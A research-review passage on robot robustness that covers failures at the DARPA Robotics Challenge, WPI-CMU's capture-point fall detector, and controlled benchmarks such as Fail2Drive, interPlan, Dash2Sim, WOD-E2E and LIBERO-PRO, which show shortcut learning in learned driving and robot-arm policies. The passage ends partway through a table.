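*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that none of the robots worked mostly on their own, though some commentators had expected them to. No robot was fully autonomous, even within one task, and none was entirely under remote control. The researchers asked the teams how much autonomy they had used and what had caused their failures, and reviewed videos of the runs. They had also competed, as WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon.

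The valve task is an example of how people and software divided the work. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain in *No Falls, No Resets* that an operator at WPI-CMU first sent the robot to the right area and drew a line over the valve in a camera image. Software then picked out the valve and determined its position. The robot put its fingers inside the wheel and turned it, while other software kept the robot balanced. If everything went to plan, most teams' operators typically only had to point out the object.

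Walking over the cinder blocks required more human help. Operators on the teams that Boston Engineering observed placed or adjusted individual footsteps, sometimes after software had suggested a route. Ackerman and Guizzo thought there was still too much remote control. They had hoped operators would press a single button and leave the robot to scan and cross the blocks.

Each stored plan covered a narrow range of situations. A plan for turning a valve had a few settings, such as the valve's position and size, which the operator and the sensors supplied during the run. The same plan worked for a valve half a metre further to the left, but not for one that needed a different kind of movement. Most teams had only one plan per task, although CHIMP had a much richer collection. Teams had little reason to write more, because they knew in advance the type of valve, the door handle, the model of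 the vehicle and roughly what the surprise tasks would be.

Atkeson and colleagues describe the most autonomy anyone could reasonably have expected, though no robot in the contest achieved it. An operator would tell the robot to turn valve 204 anticlockwise through 360 degrees. The robot would find the valve on a map, search a library of plans for many types of valve, and adapt the closest plan.

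General planning software was less dependable than a plan written for one job. WPI-CMU used the TrajOpt program to compute some arm movements during the run. It was slow and often produced movements that the robot couldn't use, so an operator had to check each one. The team concluded that it should have computed all movements in advance and adjusted them to the position of the target. That would have made the robot more reliable on this course but not on others.

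People hold stair rails, steady themselves against walls and grip door frames without thinking, but none of the robots did. Atkeson and colleagues remark that "even drunk people are smart enough to use nearby supports". A handhold makes a step physically easier but harder to control, because each new point of contact changes the equations that the controller solves, and the commands to the joints can jump at the moment of contact. Programmers therefore avoided contact where they could. IHMC also avoided it because faulty wrist sensors and stiff joints gave its Atlas poor control over how hard its arms pushed.

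### Small differences and undetected bugs

The failures that teams reported to Atkeson and colleagues were often mundane. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit at the contest was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The robot from AIST-NEDO, a Japanese team, misjudged the ground level by 4 cm and fell as it came off the cinder blocks. Changes in friction caused problems for CHIMP. WPI-CMU had to change several settings that had been stable throughout practice, perhaps because its robot was running on a battery for the first time.

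These differences would hardly have troubled a person. A robot that calculates where to place its foot can fall because of a 4 cm error, since the foot meets the ground earlier or later than calculated. A longer drill bit could make a stored movement fail if the plan has no variable for the bit's length.

Members of WPI-CMU had seen the same thing in Learning Locomotion, an earlier DARPA project, when behaviours that had worked perfectly in their laboratories failed or became erratic on an "identical" setup at a DARPA test site. Other groups in that project had the same experience. Supposedly identical sites can still differ in dust, temperature or how slippery a surface is, and the same robot can change from one day to the next. Atkeson and colleagues list more than a dozen such effects that had made their robot models inaccurate, including leaking hydraulic oil, humidity, and the bending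 of parts that the models treated as rigid.

IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU had each tested extensively in simulation and on real robots in copies of the course, but each still had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance. IHMC had taken particular care over its software, but it told Ackerman and Guizzo that a bug made its robot register its whole foot as being on a stair when only half of it was. The robot stepped up, lost its balance and fell.

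Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation would have helped much. They are equally doubtful about formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, because the proof has to assume a tidier world than the one the robot works in. They ask whether robots can become reliable only through vastly more testing in varied real places, and note that carmakers do this at huge expense and still have recalls.

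Worn and broken parts also caused problems. WPI-CMU's Atlas typically ran for hours, or at most days, before something failed, and its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. The team still relied on picking up the drill with two hands, which was the better method when both arms worked. The right forearm failed during the drill task on the second day. IHMC used one hand and succeeded on both days.

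### Operator errors

Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error, which led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. WPI-CMU's members had expected the robots to be the main problem. Afterwards they called operator errors the biggest threat to the robots' stability and performance, though they also credited the operators with most of what had gone well. The operators had practised for months, but they were working under time pressure and with incomplete data.

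*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) provides the most systematic evidence on the operators. Observers sat in the control rooms of the 20 teams that agreed to take part and watched all 23 robots on the course. They divided each task into smaller steps, recorded attempts, times and critical incidents, and compared these with how each team controlled its robot. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the work between operator and robot, and if they combined camera images, laser scans and the simulated robot in one display that operators could view from several angles.

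Boston Engineering, drawing on the same observations, found little connection between a team's success and how much autonomy its robot had, and a stronger one with training. Highly trained teams that simulated a movement before carrying it out were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that didn't. But teams chose their own methods, and a well-funded team with experienced programmers might have had better training, better displays and a better robot, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each.

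The evaluators also used what they had learned at the trials to forecast the scores. Their forecasts were within one point for 71% of teams, while random guesses would have been that close for 31%. The teams' own forecasts were that close for only 45%, despite months of practice on copies of the course.

It is often unclear whether the operator is to blame for a failure. An operator who makes a robot turn its hand beside the valve instead of on it may have seen the hand in the right place on the display. Boston Engineering counts this kind of failed grasp as a gap in the interface. IHMC's other fall, on the rubble, happened because a long step forward and down took the robot's ankle to its limit. One could blame the operator's choice, the planning software or the ankle.

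### Stopping the robot before it falls

WPI-CMU's robot was the only one that attempted every task on both days without falling or needing people to touch it. Part of the reason was a detector that stopped the robot when it was about to push itself over. The team thought researchers had paid too much attention to robots that get shoved and too little to robots that lean too hard on a wall or snag on a door frame.

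The detector builds on a quantity called the capture point. A moving robot can come to rest without taking a step only if this point lies within the area that its feet enclose, known as the support polygon. For a robot whose centre of mass stays at a constant height, the formula is

capture point = c + v × √(z/g)

Here c is the position of the centre of mass projected onto the ground, v is its horizontal velocity, z is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. When a robot is moving towards its toes, its capture point is further forward than its centre of mass and so gives an earlier warning.

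It leaves out any steady force from a wall or a door frame. WPI-CMU's software estimated that force by comparing how the centre of mass actually moved with how the robot's model predicted it would move. It then added a correction:

corrected capture point = c + v × √(z/g) + Δ

For a horizontal force F on a robot of mass m, the correction Δ is F × z/(m × g). In practice Δ also includes any error in the model's estimate of where the centre of mass is.

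If a hypothetical 150 kg robot with its centre of mass 1 metre above the ground drifts backwards at 10 cm per second, the velocity term moves the point about 3 cm backwards. If a wall pushes the robot backwards with a force of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object, the correction also moves the point backwards, by about 7 cm. If the permitted limit is 8 cm behind the centre of mass, neither effect would set off the detector by itself, but together they would.

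While the robot was using its arms, the software checked that the corrected capture point stayed inside a safe region somewhat smaller than the support polygon. If the point left that region, the software cancelled all planned arm movements and held the robot in its current pose, with the balance controller still running. An operator then assessed the situation and manually moved the robot out of trouble. This resembles a robotaxi stopping and calling for remote assistance, except that these operators could control the robot's joints directly.

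According to Atkeson and colleagues, the detector prevented two falls during the finals. One came on the second day, when the right forearm broke as the robot began to cut the wall. The loose forearm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, and the operator recovered it. At the rehearsal, the robot's head cage had jammed against the door frame. A related check detected an unexpected sideways force, and the software delayed lifting the foot, which kept the robot on both legs until the operator could intervene.

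In both cases the software needed only to measure that the robot was close to falling, not to recognise what had gone wrong. It had no category for a broken forearm or a jammed head cage. A general safeguard of this kind could reduce the danger of a long tail, since many different surprises end in the same loss of balance.

The method had limits. It assumed that the robot had caused the force itself, but the right response to an outside shove may be to take a quick step instead of freezing. WPI-CMU switched the detector off while the robot climbed out of the car, because reliable recovery movements were hard to find there. The method also depended on the robot walking slowly, at four seconds per step, so that it could pause at almost any moment. On the first day the robot put a foot down across two cinder blocks instead of one, and it was the operators who noticed and worked out how to recover.

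IHMC had a simpler version, in which a beep warned the operator when the robot's capture point was about 2 cm out of place and arm movements stopped automatically at 4 cm. IHMC reported that operators no longer had to check every arm movement three times for collisions. It also found that its robot walked faster and fell less often when a fall wouldn't end the run, because the operators' attitudes changed.

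### Two teams from Carnegie Mellon

WPI-CMU had a top-heavy biped and expected trouble, but Tartan Rescue, from Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center, had a robot that moved on tracks fitted to its four limbs. The robot, CHIMP, weighed 443 pounds (about 200 kg). Before the finals, Pratt had cited it as an example of a robot that essentially couldn't fall.

CHIMP fell on the first day. According to Popular Science, it fell because it had left its arms stretched out after opening the door and the floor inside sloped two or three degrees differently from the ground outside. After several failed attempts, it got back onto all fours and carried on. It was the only robot in the finals that got up after a fall without human help. CHIMP finished all eight tasks that day with less than five minutes to spare, so it would probably have lost at least one point if it had received a ten-minute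 penalty.

CHIMP did worse on the second day. As Atkeson and colleagues understood it, CHIMP lost its radio link during several tasks, including the drive, and crashed the car. WPI-CMU also lost its link that day, for at least six minutes, while its robot stood in front of the stairs. Neither team had planned for losing the link where DARPA had promised full communications. Atkeson and colleagues think CHIMP could easily have stopped the car by itself, and they admit they could have programmed their own robot to carry on.

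WPI-CMU scored seven points on both days, losing the point for the drill task each time. It came seventh and Tartan Rescue third. In this report's terms, WPI-CMU's robot was more robust and Tartan Rescue's CHIMP was better at recovery. The scoring favoured CHIMP because one excellent run counted for more than two good ones, but the operator of a damaged nuclear plant might prefer the more consistent robot.

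The two teams later disagreed about why CHIMP fell. Tartan Rescue had aimed to be fast, whereas WPI-CMU went slowly and finished its first run with only about 30 seconds left. One claim was that CHIMP would have stayed upright if it had gone as slowly as WPI-CMU's robot. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast, but they did conclude that hurrying caused operators to make mistakes. An operator in a hurry might, for instance, leave the robot's arms out, so the two explanations partly overlap. Atkeson and colleagues belonged to one of the two teams, and a single fall is too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

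### What the contest reveals about unusual situations

The contest provides only limited evidence that robots fail when they encounter something strange, though the videos of toppling robots could easily give that impression. The course contained hardly anything strange, and the official surprises were a lever and a plug that most teams had expected. Many robots failed at tasks their teams had rehearsed for months, because of a slightly different tool, a few centimetres of error, a bug, a broken part or a wrong command.

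These failures suggest that the robots had narrow competence, and are therefore poor evidence for the long tail. A robot that can't tolerate a longer drill bit will fail often even if nothing rare happens, and logging more rare events would do little to help it. Because the course had so few surprises, we also can't infer from the contest how the same robots would have handled many of them. Atkeson and colleagues judged that none could have coped with a site as complex as Fukushima.

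The evidence on causes is weaker than the evidence on results. Judges and cameras recorded the scores, times and falls, but the explanations came mostly from the teams, which volunteered them afterwards. A team may not know why its robot fell, and WPI-CMU could only guess that the battery had upset its settings. An engineering group may also find it less embarrassing to blame an operator's slip under pressure than a badly designed controller. However, three leading teams admitted to undetected bugs, which suggests that they were fairly frank.

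Atkeson and colleagues attribute a large fraction of the errors to operators but give no count by cause. The independent observers in the control rooms also saw operator mistakes, along with failures of balance, sensing, software and communications. The evidence shows that people and small deviations caused many failures, but not what share each caused.

### A bust or a step forward

Writers drew opposite conclusions from the two-day finals. Popular Science called the contest a failure and compared the finals with the tasks DARPA had announced in 2012, nearly all of which had become easier.

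| Announced in 2012 | Done in the 2015 finals |
|---|---|
| Drive a utility vehicle | Drive a vehicle with the robot already in place, usually with added aids |
| Cross rubble and clear debris from an entrance | Cross cinder blocks or push through eight pieces of debris |
| Open a door and enter | Unchanged |
| Climb an industrial ladder | Climb four stairs |
| Break through a concrete panel | Cut a marked hole in drywall |
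| Find and close a valve near a leak | Turn the only valve on the course |
| Connect a fire hose | Pull a lever, or move a plug held in place by magnets |

Robohub had warned readers against such a judgement while the videos of falls were spreading, and compared the finals with the trials 18 months earlier. In the finals, the robots had no safety ropes, needed less remote control, and had a much worse radio link to their operators. The audience saw so many falls partly because the conditions had become more realistic.

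Both comparisons are fair but limited. The comparison with DARPA's original plan shows how far the robots were from useful disaster work, and the comparison with the trials shows that they were improving. But nobody can measure the improvement from the scores, because DARPA changed the tasks, time limit and rules all at once. The obstacle course was also easier in some respects in the finals than in the trials, since robots could avoid the kind of rubble they handled less well.

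Optimists in 2015 pointed to DARPA's driving contests, where every vehicle failed in 2004 but cars drove through a mock city three years later. Atkeson and colleagues expected dramatic improvements if DARPA held more robotics contests. But a disaster robot has to grip, push and climb as well as avoid obstacles, and one success with cars is weak evidence for such a forecast. The scores from Pomona also don't measure how well newer legged robots would perform, since those may have sturdier bodies and different control software.

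## Controlled tests of driving systems

In a simulator, researchers can isolate the effect of a single change by running the same street and traffic with and without it. The DARPA contest did not allow this. Most simulator tests are closed-loop, which means the software's actions change what it encounters next. In an open-loop test, the software only proposes a path through a recorded scene, and its proposal does not affect the recording.

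### When the test repeats the training

Most academic groups run their closed-loop tests in a simulator called CARLA. It includes scripted hazards, such as roadworks, a badly parked car or a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark, has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of scenario. Developers usually train their models on the same kinds of scenario, with the same cones, signs and vehicles.

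Scores on Bench2Drive have been rising. SimLingo, a model from 2025, solved 67% of the routes, and *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 76% for an improved version. But a model can pass such a test through shortcut learning, by recognising the scenario and repeating the manoeuvre paired with it in training.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, looked for shortcuts in their own model. The simulator gives PlanT 2.0 a map of the road and a list of nearby objects with their true positions, and the model plans a path from these without using cameras. It learned from recordings of PDM-Lite, a program of hand-written rules that can solve all the standard scenarios. Because the input is a list, the researchers could move or delete one object and see how the planned path changed.

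Researchers tested PlanT 2.0 by altering a scene in which roadworks block the car's lane, which the model normally steers around. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the model still planned to swerve. When they left the large warning sign in the car's lane but deleted the cones behind it, the model planned to drive straight on. It had learned to react to cones wherever they stood, rather than to any obstacle in its way.

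The researchers also placed the car closer to the obstacle than in training. PlanT 2.0 planned its usual lane change, which was now too gradual to avoid a collision. PDM-Lite always changes lanes in much the same way, so its recordings contained few sharper turns for PlanT 2.0 to copy. Ross and Bagnell analysed this weakness of imitation learning.

The model's scores showed none of this. On Longest6 v2, a set of routes without the harder scenarios, PlanT 2.0 scored 74.7 points, and its teacher scored 73.

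PlanT 2.0's score on CARLA's official validation routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when the test town was left out of its training data. Part of the fall could be due to unfamiliar streets, but the town had supplied almost 40% of the training data, so removing it also made the data less varied. The comparison can't separate the two causes.

### One change at a time

In April 2026 the same three researchers, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, published *Fail2Drive*, a benchmark designed to avoid that problem. It has 100 pairs of routes, and each route is a couple of hundred metres long. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic. The first is an ordinary CARLA route, and the second adds or alters one thing, so a drop in score from the first to the second measures the effect of that change. The changes belong to 17 new classes of scenario, which developers are not allowed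 to train on.

The main measure is CARLA's driving score:

driving score = route completion × infraction score

Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction score starts at 1 and shrinks by a set factor for each collision or other offence. If a car finished its route but committed one offence with a factor of 0.6, for example, it would score 100 × 0.6 = 60. The success rate is stricter, since it counts only the routes on which the car solved the scenario correctly. The researchers combine the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low:

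harmonic mean = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

On the ordinary routes, SimLingo had a driving score of 82.6 and a success rate of 79.3%, which gives a harmonic mean of 80.9. On the altered routes, it had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0%, which gives a harmonic mean of 62.2. The harmonic mean therefore fell by 23.1%.

The researchers tested seven learned models and averaged three runs of each. SimLingo and Orion are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are driving policies built on a model pretrained on images and text.

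| Model | Main input | Success, ordinary routes | Success, altered routes | Relative drop in success | Relative drop in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% | 17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% | 23.1% |
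| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% | 25.0% |

Every model did worse on the altered routes. Success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points.

A model with a smaller drop can still drive worse than one with a larger drop. Orion had the smallest drop, but it had solved only about half of the ordinary routes. TransFuser++ lost twice as large a share of its successes and still did better than Orion on the altered routes. PlanT 2.0 was the best of the seven models on ordinary routes and had the largest drop.

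### Which changes did the most damage

The researchers looked more closely at the four models that drove reliably on ordinary routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They sorted the new scenarios by what the car has to do. Each drop in the table is the average of the four models' relative drops in harmonic mean. The scores before the change are calculated from the published drops.

| What the car has to do | Example | Average score before | Average score after | Average relative drop |
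|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave in a new way | Wait at a fully blocked road | 86 | 39 | 53.6% |
| Steer round an unfamiliar obstacle | Pass a car parked at an odd angle | 62 | 41 | 33.6% |
| Slow down for something unfamiliar | Brake for a deer instead of a pedestrian | 82 | 76 | 7.2% |
| Ignore something irrelevant | Drive past roadworks in another lane | 91 | 86 | 4.4% |

The models ended up with almost the same scores on new behaviour and unfamiliar obstacles. Their scores dropped much more on new behaviour only because they had started lower on obstacles. They found it difficult to steer round even familiar ones.

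In pairs that test an unfamiliar obstacle, the ordinary route contains a familiar one, so the drop measures the effect of unfamiliarity. But in pairs that test a blocked road, the ordinary route contains no hazard, so the 53.6% also includes the difficulty of dealing with any hazard.

The models coped fairly well when they only had to slow down. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to brake for a deer or a zebra, which have long, visible legs, than for a pig or a crocodile. Vandalised or partly covered stop signs made no difference to three of the four models. SimLingo's stop-sign offences rose from 6% of runs to 33% because it detected the signs but stopped too far from the line. CARLA penalises this, so some lost points don't reflect dangerous driving.

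Irrelevant objects caused the least trouble, but SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 still drove about 10% slower when such objects were present. PlanT 2.0 also made a full evasive manoeuvre around a single mailbox on the centre line, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone would stand in CARLA's roadworks.

### Three failures in detail

In one class of scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. The car should stop and wait for 60 seconds, after which the obstacle disappears. CARLA's standard obstacles can always be passed, so the models' training included no examples of waiting for one to disappear. TransFuser++ did best, with a drop of 26.7%, but it still didn't stop reliably. In one run it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed. As in Waymo's flood recall, the failure was in planning rather than perception.

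In the second case, a wall stands across the road, and four times out of five it carries a life-size photograph of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 points to zero, so none of them completed a single run successfully. SimLingo planned a path into the photograph and correctly identified a car in it.

The models failed at walls showing plain brick as well as at those showing a photograph, which might fool a camera and perhaps a person. The photograph also doesn't explain the failures of PlanT 2.0, which receives no images, or TransFuser++, which has lidar as well as a camera. Lidar should detect a wall whatever is printed on it. The failures at the blocked road and the wall both suggest that the models lacked a general rule to stop when there was no way through.

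The third case repeats the earlier roadworks experiment, this time with the car driving. With the cones removed and the large warning sign still in place, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 points to zero. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, falling from 33 points to zero when the researchers removed it, though 33 was already a low score for complete roadworks. SimLingo lost less without the sign, falling from 76 to 56. Models trained in the same simulator were relying on different parts of the scene, so a developer who fixed one model's shortcut would have learned little about the next model's.

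More ordinary changes caused similar failures. When a small group of people walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo collided with them in 87% of runs. It often produced text about following a car or a cyclist that wasn't there. All four models' scores fell to between 11 and 23 points when they faced new obstacles that were large and plainly visible, although many of these objects came from the same collection as CARLA's own.

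With 100 pairs spread over 17 classes, each class has only about six. A different choice of routes could noticeably change the results for a single class, and even more so for one variation within it. The overall pattern is more secure, since performance declined for all seven models.

### True positions and written rules

Learned drivers can fail even when they don't have to recognise unfamiliar objects. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object, but its score still fell from 86.4 points to 64.8, below that of TransFuser++, which has to work out what is there from its sensors. PlanT 2.0's failures came from how it turned a correct picture of the scene into a path, so better cameras or a better object detector would not have fixed them.

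That doesn't rule out perception errors as a cause of failure in the other models. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often predicted that an oddly parked car was facing the way parked cars always face in CARLA. PlanT 2.0 is also only one design, and it learned from a single teacher with very regular behavior. A planner with more varied training might do better with the same information.

The researchers also tested an extended version of the teacher, PDM-Lite, whose score fell 1.7%, from 96.3 points to 94.6. This shows that a driver with full information can solve the routes, so the learned models weren't failing at something impossible. It doesn't show that written rules cope with surprises and learned models don't, because the researchers had extended the program to cover the new scenarios, including the blocked road.

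### Real recordings with added trouble

A fairer trial would test rules in situations their programmers hadn't prepared for. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* with a benchmark called interPlan, built on nuPlan, a large collection of real drives with its own closed-loop simulator. Like PlanT 2.0, the planners receive the positions of objects directly.

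The researchers first looked for hard cases among the existing recordings. From a test set, they selected the 51 scenarios in which PDM-Closed, the best rule-based planner, scored below 60%. Most were useless because 28 had simulation faults, such as the car starting off the road or a simulated driver running a red light, and another 13 were basic errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten were collisions, some caused by quirks in how the simulator moves pedestrians and merging cars.

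One test uses 80 scenarios adapted from ordinary nuPlan scenes, ten for each of eight types. Some add crashed cars, roadworks, parked vehicles or jaywalkers, and others change the destination so that the car has to change lanes. A planner scores zero for a scenario if it causes a collision or gets stuck behind the obstacle.

PDM-Closed scored 42 on interPlan, compared with 92 on common scenarios. Seven of the eight established planners scored zero at accident sites. The learned planners, trained on ordinary nuPlan drives, did worse overall than the rule-based ones, and the best learned planner scored 25. A hybrid that used a language model to choose the manoeuvre scored 53.

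PDM-Closed's score fell because its designers gave it no way to change lanes. It did not reach the correct lane in any of the 30 scenarios that required a change. More surprisingly, it scored 92 on the standard test despite this limitation, which reflects how little the test required more than how well the planner drove.

The fall from 92 to 42 is not comparable with the drops in Fail2Drive because the 80 scenarios have no matched ordinary versions, and Hallgarten and colleagues added new penalties to the scoring. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes an extension of the benchmark with another 80 fixed scenarios. Its developers report the results on these scenarios separately from the original scores.

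### Roadworks from dashcams

*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) used roadworks that people had driven through. It reconstructed each scene in three dimensions from dashcam videos from 17 US cities and placed it on a public street map. The resulting collection, ROADWork4D, contains 4,244 scenes.

Reconstruction from a single camera is error-prone, so Ghosh and colleagues checked each scene by replaying the human's own drive in the simulator. All the drivers in the videos had avoided accidents, so a low score for the replay probably meant that the reconstruction or the map was wrong. They kept the 2,201 scenes in which the replay scored above 90 and used those to test planners.

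The filter may have removed some of the most awkward scenes, because the simulator deducts points for hard braking and near misses even when the driver did the right thing. The videos also show only daytime driving in good weather.

The planners had trained on ordinary nuPlan drives, and they again received the positions of objects directly.

| Planner | Type | Score | Scenes with a collision | Score without moving traffic |
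|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 32.2 |
| Pluto, learned part only | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 31.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 2.2% | 56.4 |
| Pluto, complete | Learned, with a rule-based safety mechanism | 57.5 | 4.7% | 62.2 |

The last column shows scores from a second run with only the car and the fixed objects. Most scores hardly changed, so the planners' main difficulty was the layout, not other road users. Cones often guide traffic across a lane marking or into a lane that would normally be wrong, but several planners kept following the usual lane.

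The three planners scored low for different reasons, with very different consequences. PlanTF rarely hit anything because it barely moved. Diffusion Planner kept moving and crashed in about half the scenes. PDM-Closed was safe but often got stuck.

Adding the safety mechanism to Pluto raised its score from 32.7 to 57.5 and more than halved its collisions. This gives some support to Koopman's pairing of a learned "doer" with a simpler "checker". But even with the mechanism, Pluto was not good at roadworks, scoring only 68.8 under a more lenient rule that let the car use any mapped lane on its route.

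Some of the shortfall may come from differences in maps and sensor data rather than from the roadworks. The planners had learned from precise maps and professional sensors, but in this test they used a public map that sometimes omits lane widths and the curves at junctions. Replaying the human drive shows that a good path was available, but not how the same planners would have scored on ordinary streets reconstructed from a dashcam. Testing them on such streets would have provided a control, as the pairs in Fail2Drive do.

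### Rare events from Waymo's own logs

Waymo has published a test made from its own recordings. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 20-second segments of situations such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and people in uniform directing traffic.

Waymo searched its driving logs for unusual events using a combination of rules and a language model. In a trial on about 6.4 million miles of driving, the search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, that would be roughly four miles, so the events are uncommon, but many are not once-in-a-lifetime. The search could have missed things that Waymo's software failed to detect, because the rules relied on labels the software had attached to the recordings.

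In this open-loop test, a model receives the camera images up to a critical moment and proposes a path for the next five seconds. Researchers usually score each proposal by its distance from the path the car actually took, but there is often more than one good response. Waymo instead had trained raters grade three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for each serious fault, such as a near miss, and one for a minor fault, such as needless braking.

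A model whose path stays close enough to a graded one receives that path's grade, and beyond that distance the grade shrinks quickly:

score = grade × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the model's distance from the graded path, divided by the permitted distance. At speeds above about 25 mph, the permitted sideways distance after three seconds is 1 metre. A path 1.2 metres to the side of a path graded 10 therefore scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The test uses whichever of the three graded paths gives the best result, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and sets a minimum score of 4.

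The best of the models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored 7.99, and the others scored between 7.5 and 7.8. Its developers had trained it to maximise this score, which may explain part of its lead. Distance from the real path was a poor guide to the raters' opinion, and one of the models closest to that path got one of the lower scores.

An average of 8 is hard to interpret. A model could get it with perfect paths in two-thirds of the scenes and hopeless ones in the rest, because hopeless paths still get 4 points each. The score also doesn't reflect failures that build up from small mistakes, since the car never moves to where the model would have taken it. Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test because realistic simulation of the cameras would have required too much computing power.

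### From test scores to real roads

A car's failure rate on real roads depends on how often it meets each kind of situation and how likely it is to fail when it does. Controlled tests measure only how likely it is to fail in each situation. Failing at every fully blocked road is a serious defect if a car meets one every 10,000 miles, but other faults probably matter more if it meets one every ten million miles. The 22.8% in Fail2Drive likewise depends on the mix of scenarios chosen for the test. It would have been higher with more printed walls, which real cars are unlikely to meet.

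Controlled tests are much better than crash reports at finding causes. A crash report can show that a car drove into roadworks, but rarely what the car would have done without the cones. In a test, researchers can remove the cones and run the scene again.

It is less certain whether the same causes operate outside the simulator. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that success in CARLA is not enough for robustness in the real world, but they call it "a necessary prerequisite". That seems too strong, because a model that had learned from real cameras might fail in CARLA because the images look artificial, yet still drive well on a real street. Ghosh and colleagues consider it an open problem whether differences between planners in their test predict what happens on the road.

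None of the four benchmarks tested a commercial robotaxi system. The models came from research groups, and several were trained on a few hundred thousand simulated moments or a single public dataset. SimLingo uses one forward-facing camera. Waymo's cars have also had trouble with roadworks, but that trouble may have a different cause, and these results can't be used to estimate how Waymo's software would score. Waymo's baseline for its own benchmark was a deliberately simplified model, trained only on the segments the company had made public.

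## Controlled tests of robot arms and household robots

Researchers test robot arms in simulation much as the Fail2Drive team tested driving models, usually by changing one thing at a time. Most of these tests start from LIBERO, a 2023 collection of simulated household tasks.

LIBERO has 40 standard tasks in four groups of ten. The groups cover object positions, different objects, different goals, and longer tasks such as putting two moka pots on a stove. A single arm with a gripper receives camera images and a written instruction. Developers train a policy on demonstrations and usually run it 50 times on each task, so a score summarises 2,000 attempts.

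Most of the policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), and recent ones score very high. OpenVLA, from 2024, succeeds in 76.5% of attempts, and OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 version, succeeds in 97.1%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scores about 97%.

### Memorised motions

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why these scores are weak evidence of robustness. A LIBERO test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as a training task. Only the starting positions of the objects differ, and by too little for a person to notice. A policy can therefore score almost 100% by repeating the motion it learned for each scene, with small corrections.

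Researchers tested robot policies by altering a task in which an arm puts salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, it closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still put the salad dressing in the basket.

These failures are less serious than they look, because LIBERO's demonstrations show arms completing tasks. The policy had no examples of doing nothing, just as the CARLA models had none of waiting at a blocked road. Moving the object is a fairer test, because the arm can still carry out the instruction. Success collapsed for OpenVLA and for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. π0.5 handled shifts of up to about 0.4 units. The arm tended to reach for the place where the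 object had been in training.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

The LIBERO-PRO benchmark varies the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. New positions and new tasks lower success rates the most. *AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for these two kinds of change, with 800 runs per policy. OpenVLA succeeded in 0% of runs, π0 in 0.3% and π0.5 in 11%. Nearly all of π0.5's successes came when two objects had swapped places. When the instruction named a different target, π0.5 succeeded in only 1% or 2% of runs.

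Systems can score much higher when a language model acts as a planner, calling on the VLA for single skills and checking each result before choosing the next step. The VLA that Liu and colleagues used scored 50% by itself. Adding a small, untrained planner lowered the score to 18.1%, but training that planner raised it to 71%. Another system, with Anthropic's Claude Code as planner, scored 82.4%.

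However, the small planner had trained on the same altered tasks from other starting positions, and the Claude Code system could consult notes from an earlier attempt at each task. So their scores measure how well a robot handles an altered task after practice, which is close to what LIBERO already measures. A larger planner without the training or the notes scored 57.9%, only eight points above the VLA alone.

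Scores on LIBERO-PRO from different papers often can't be compared. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports averages over four kinds of change, with 20 runs per task. An average that includes new colours and reworded instructions will usually be higher than one limited to new positions and new tasks.

### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test built from the same 40 tasks. It has 10,030 variants covering seven kinds of change, and a policy normally attempts each variant once.

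| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
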